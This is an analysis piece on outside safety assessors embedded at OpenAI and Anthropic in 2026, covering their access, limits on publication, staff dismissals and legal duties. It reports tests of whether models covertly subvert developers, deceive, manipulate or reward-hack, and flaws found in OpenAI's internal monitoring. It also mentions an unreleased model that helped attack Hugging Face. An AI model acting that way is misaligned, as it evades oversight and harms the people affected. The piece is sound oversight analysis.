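An assessor with no right to publish can only give advice, which the lab can ignore. But labs have sound reasons to want some control over publication, because a report can reveal unrepaired flaws to hackers or training methods to rivals. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the seven principles OpenAI set for outside assessors in September 2026 gives the company time to fix problems before publication. A lab can protect its secrets by removing specific facts from a report, provided that the assessor keeps control of the conclusions and can tell readers that something is missing.

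Payment is the hardest condition to meet. Even when an assessor's fee is fixed, the findings might affect whether the lab hires the assessor again. Boeing paid the inspectors who acted for the FAA, and some of them felt pressure from Boeing's managers. An assessor who takes no money still needs the lab's permission to come back. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund this work.

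### The four assessors at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo is sending six people for four months. According to the plan quoted by thezvi, they will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally, and that staff could detect the reasoning behind it. Stating the claims in advance lets Apollo try to refute them. A single training task that rewarded a model for hiding its actions would count against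 the first claim, though finding many tasks without such a reward could not fully prove it.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including behaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR can choose what to look for within that run, and it will have checkpoints, samples of the model's behaviour and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not yet agreed on its scope.

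Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). They will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

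Goodfire's work looks least like an outside check. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use Goodfire's analysis of models' internal workings to correct problems during training, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. This analysis could make OpenAI's models safer without the public learning much about OpenAI. thezvi thinks the arrangement resembles contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

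The limits on publication differ too. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Transluce controls its own report but can't publish any results about internal-only models, so it couldn't tell the public if it found a danger in a model like the unreleased one that helped attack Hugging Face.

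The board's Safety and Security Committee, however, will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can raise disputes with it directly. Directors otherwise depend on executives for warnings, but for six weeks they will have a source on one subject whose findings the executives can't edit.

### What critics say, and how OpenAI answers

Many of the critics welcomed the programme but said it wasn't what Altman had promised. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones objected that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each of them. The magazine discloses in the article that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Tomek Korbak, by then a former employee, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company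 wanted to quietly withdraw, according to Boise State Public Radio.

thezvi raises a more basic problem, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce may discover that an evaluation is poor, but it won't learn whether an executive ignored a good one. The follow-up planned for early 2027 could come closer, since OpenAI has said it will include information on how evaluation results affect release decisions.

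OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, Lama Ahmad, replied that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for checking important safety claims. The company told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally. Those procedures may work well, but an employee who fears her manager is unlikely to speak up if the company has to approve the conversation first.

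Some of OpenAI's caution is understandable, because METR is also working inside Anthropic and labs worry that assessors could carry trade secrets to a rival. This is presumably why OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The worry explains why OpenAI might hide a model's design, but it is a much weaker reason for OpenAI to choose which employees an assessor may interview about a safety test.

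### Anthropic's broader access for METR

Anthropic announced its own arrangement a month earlier, on 15 October. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

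| | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers | Quality of alignment evaluations | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
| Contact with staff | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, others on request | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
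| Publication | Two reports, with redactions | One report, on released models only, with redactions | Its own assessments, with narrowly defined redactions that it may publicly question |

Anthropic's terms for METR are better on all three points. They cover the company's practices as well as its models, and the staff don't have to wait for an introduction. But most of Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. The company is setting up three tiers, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs permission to publish.

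Anthropic also made concessions during the negotiations. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had published its own demands, which included private interviews with staff and timely publication.

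UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because Anthropic chose METR, while a bank can't choose its inspectors or send them home, and its regulator can order it to change.

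Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. A joint investment of this size gives Accenture a reason to want the partnership to last, even though it isn't a shareholding.

### Three dismissals and two kinds of channel

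OpenAI fired Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026, about six weeks before it announced its assessors. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to The Standard. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the information allegedly went to an outside AI safety organisation.

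Free Press Journal, also drawing on the Journal, gives more of the company's account. OpenAI suspected the three of passing internal details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing Signal messages. Its security team called them into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their Signal chats.

The three deny breaking any rules and say they were trying to encourage more open collaboration across the field. Balesni says OpenAI dismissed him for "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations". He also says he watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access during his last week there, and asked colleagues why those talks were necessary after Altman's pledge.

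Some of the contact was certainly legitimate. Greenblatt was one of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's agreement, and Korbak was its technical contact for that investigation. The dispute is therefore about what information passed, how, and with whose permission.

When employees talk to an assessor through an authorised channel, the company knows who is talking and can hold back secrets that would help a rival or a hacker. This control is valuable because employees can't always judge which details are dangerous, but it also lets the company hold back facts that are merely embarrassing. Employees can pass those facts to an assessor through an unauthorised channel, but they can pass on trade secrets just as easily. If they use disappearing messages, it is hard for either side to prove afterwards what the messages said.

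An assessor needs evidence more than opinions, and a confidentiality policy restricts evidence even when people are free to criticise. In September Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI could cite that post to show that it tolerates dissent. But in 2024 it also fired a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

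Whoever is right about the dismissals, remaining employees may now say less to assessors out of fear, even in conversations that OpenAI permits. The company could reduce that fear by publishing a list of subjects that any employee may discuss with an embedded assessor without asking first.

### Voluntary promises and legal duties

Both programmes are voluntary. At the end of September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging that their companies would work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. President Donald Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. According to ITPro, OpenAI said its assessments support its commitments under the accord. That may well be true even if the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, because he promised employee-like access, which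 goes further than the independent assessment the accord calls for.

State laws will make some of this compulsory. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, and California has passed a law to create a registry of auditors. A lab can't drop a legal duty when its chief executive changes his mind. But annual audits are infrequent for companies that release a model every few months, and GovAI recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. A registry can help the public judge who is qualified to audit a lab, but it doesn't give auditors access to the lab's logs or protect employees who talk to them.

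### What outsiders can check, and what they will miss

Outsiders are good at testing a specific claim, sometimes better than the people who made it. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers found several new weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary, with no account of what OpenAI had removed.

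Investigating a whole incident proved harder. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who looked into the Hugging Face attack had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong.

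Even a well-staffed outside team will miss most daily decisions. Transluce's six weeks cover about 12% of a year. Outside assessors won't be present when a manager tells an evaluator that her repeat test must wait, or when an evaluator picks an easier test because the launch is close. A colleague at the next desk would hear about the postponed test the same afternoon. Permanent assessors with access to internal chat might notice some of these decisions, as internal auditors might, but they would still have to know where to look among thousands of messages.

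Assessors also can't stop anything themselves. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Publishing findings puts pressure on a lab, but usually weeks or months after a dangerous run has finished. If Transluce found in January that one of OpenAI's evaluations overlooks deception, the company's Safety and Security Committee would still have to decide whether to hold back a release, and its staff would have to notice if the same flaw returned in March.
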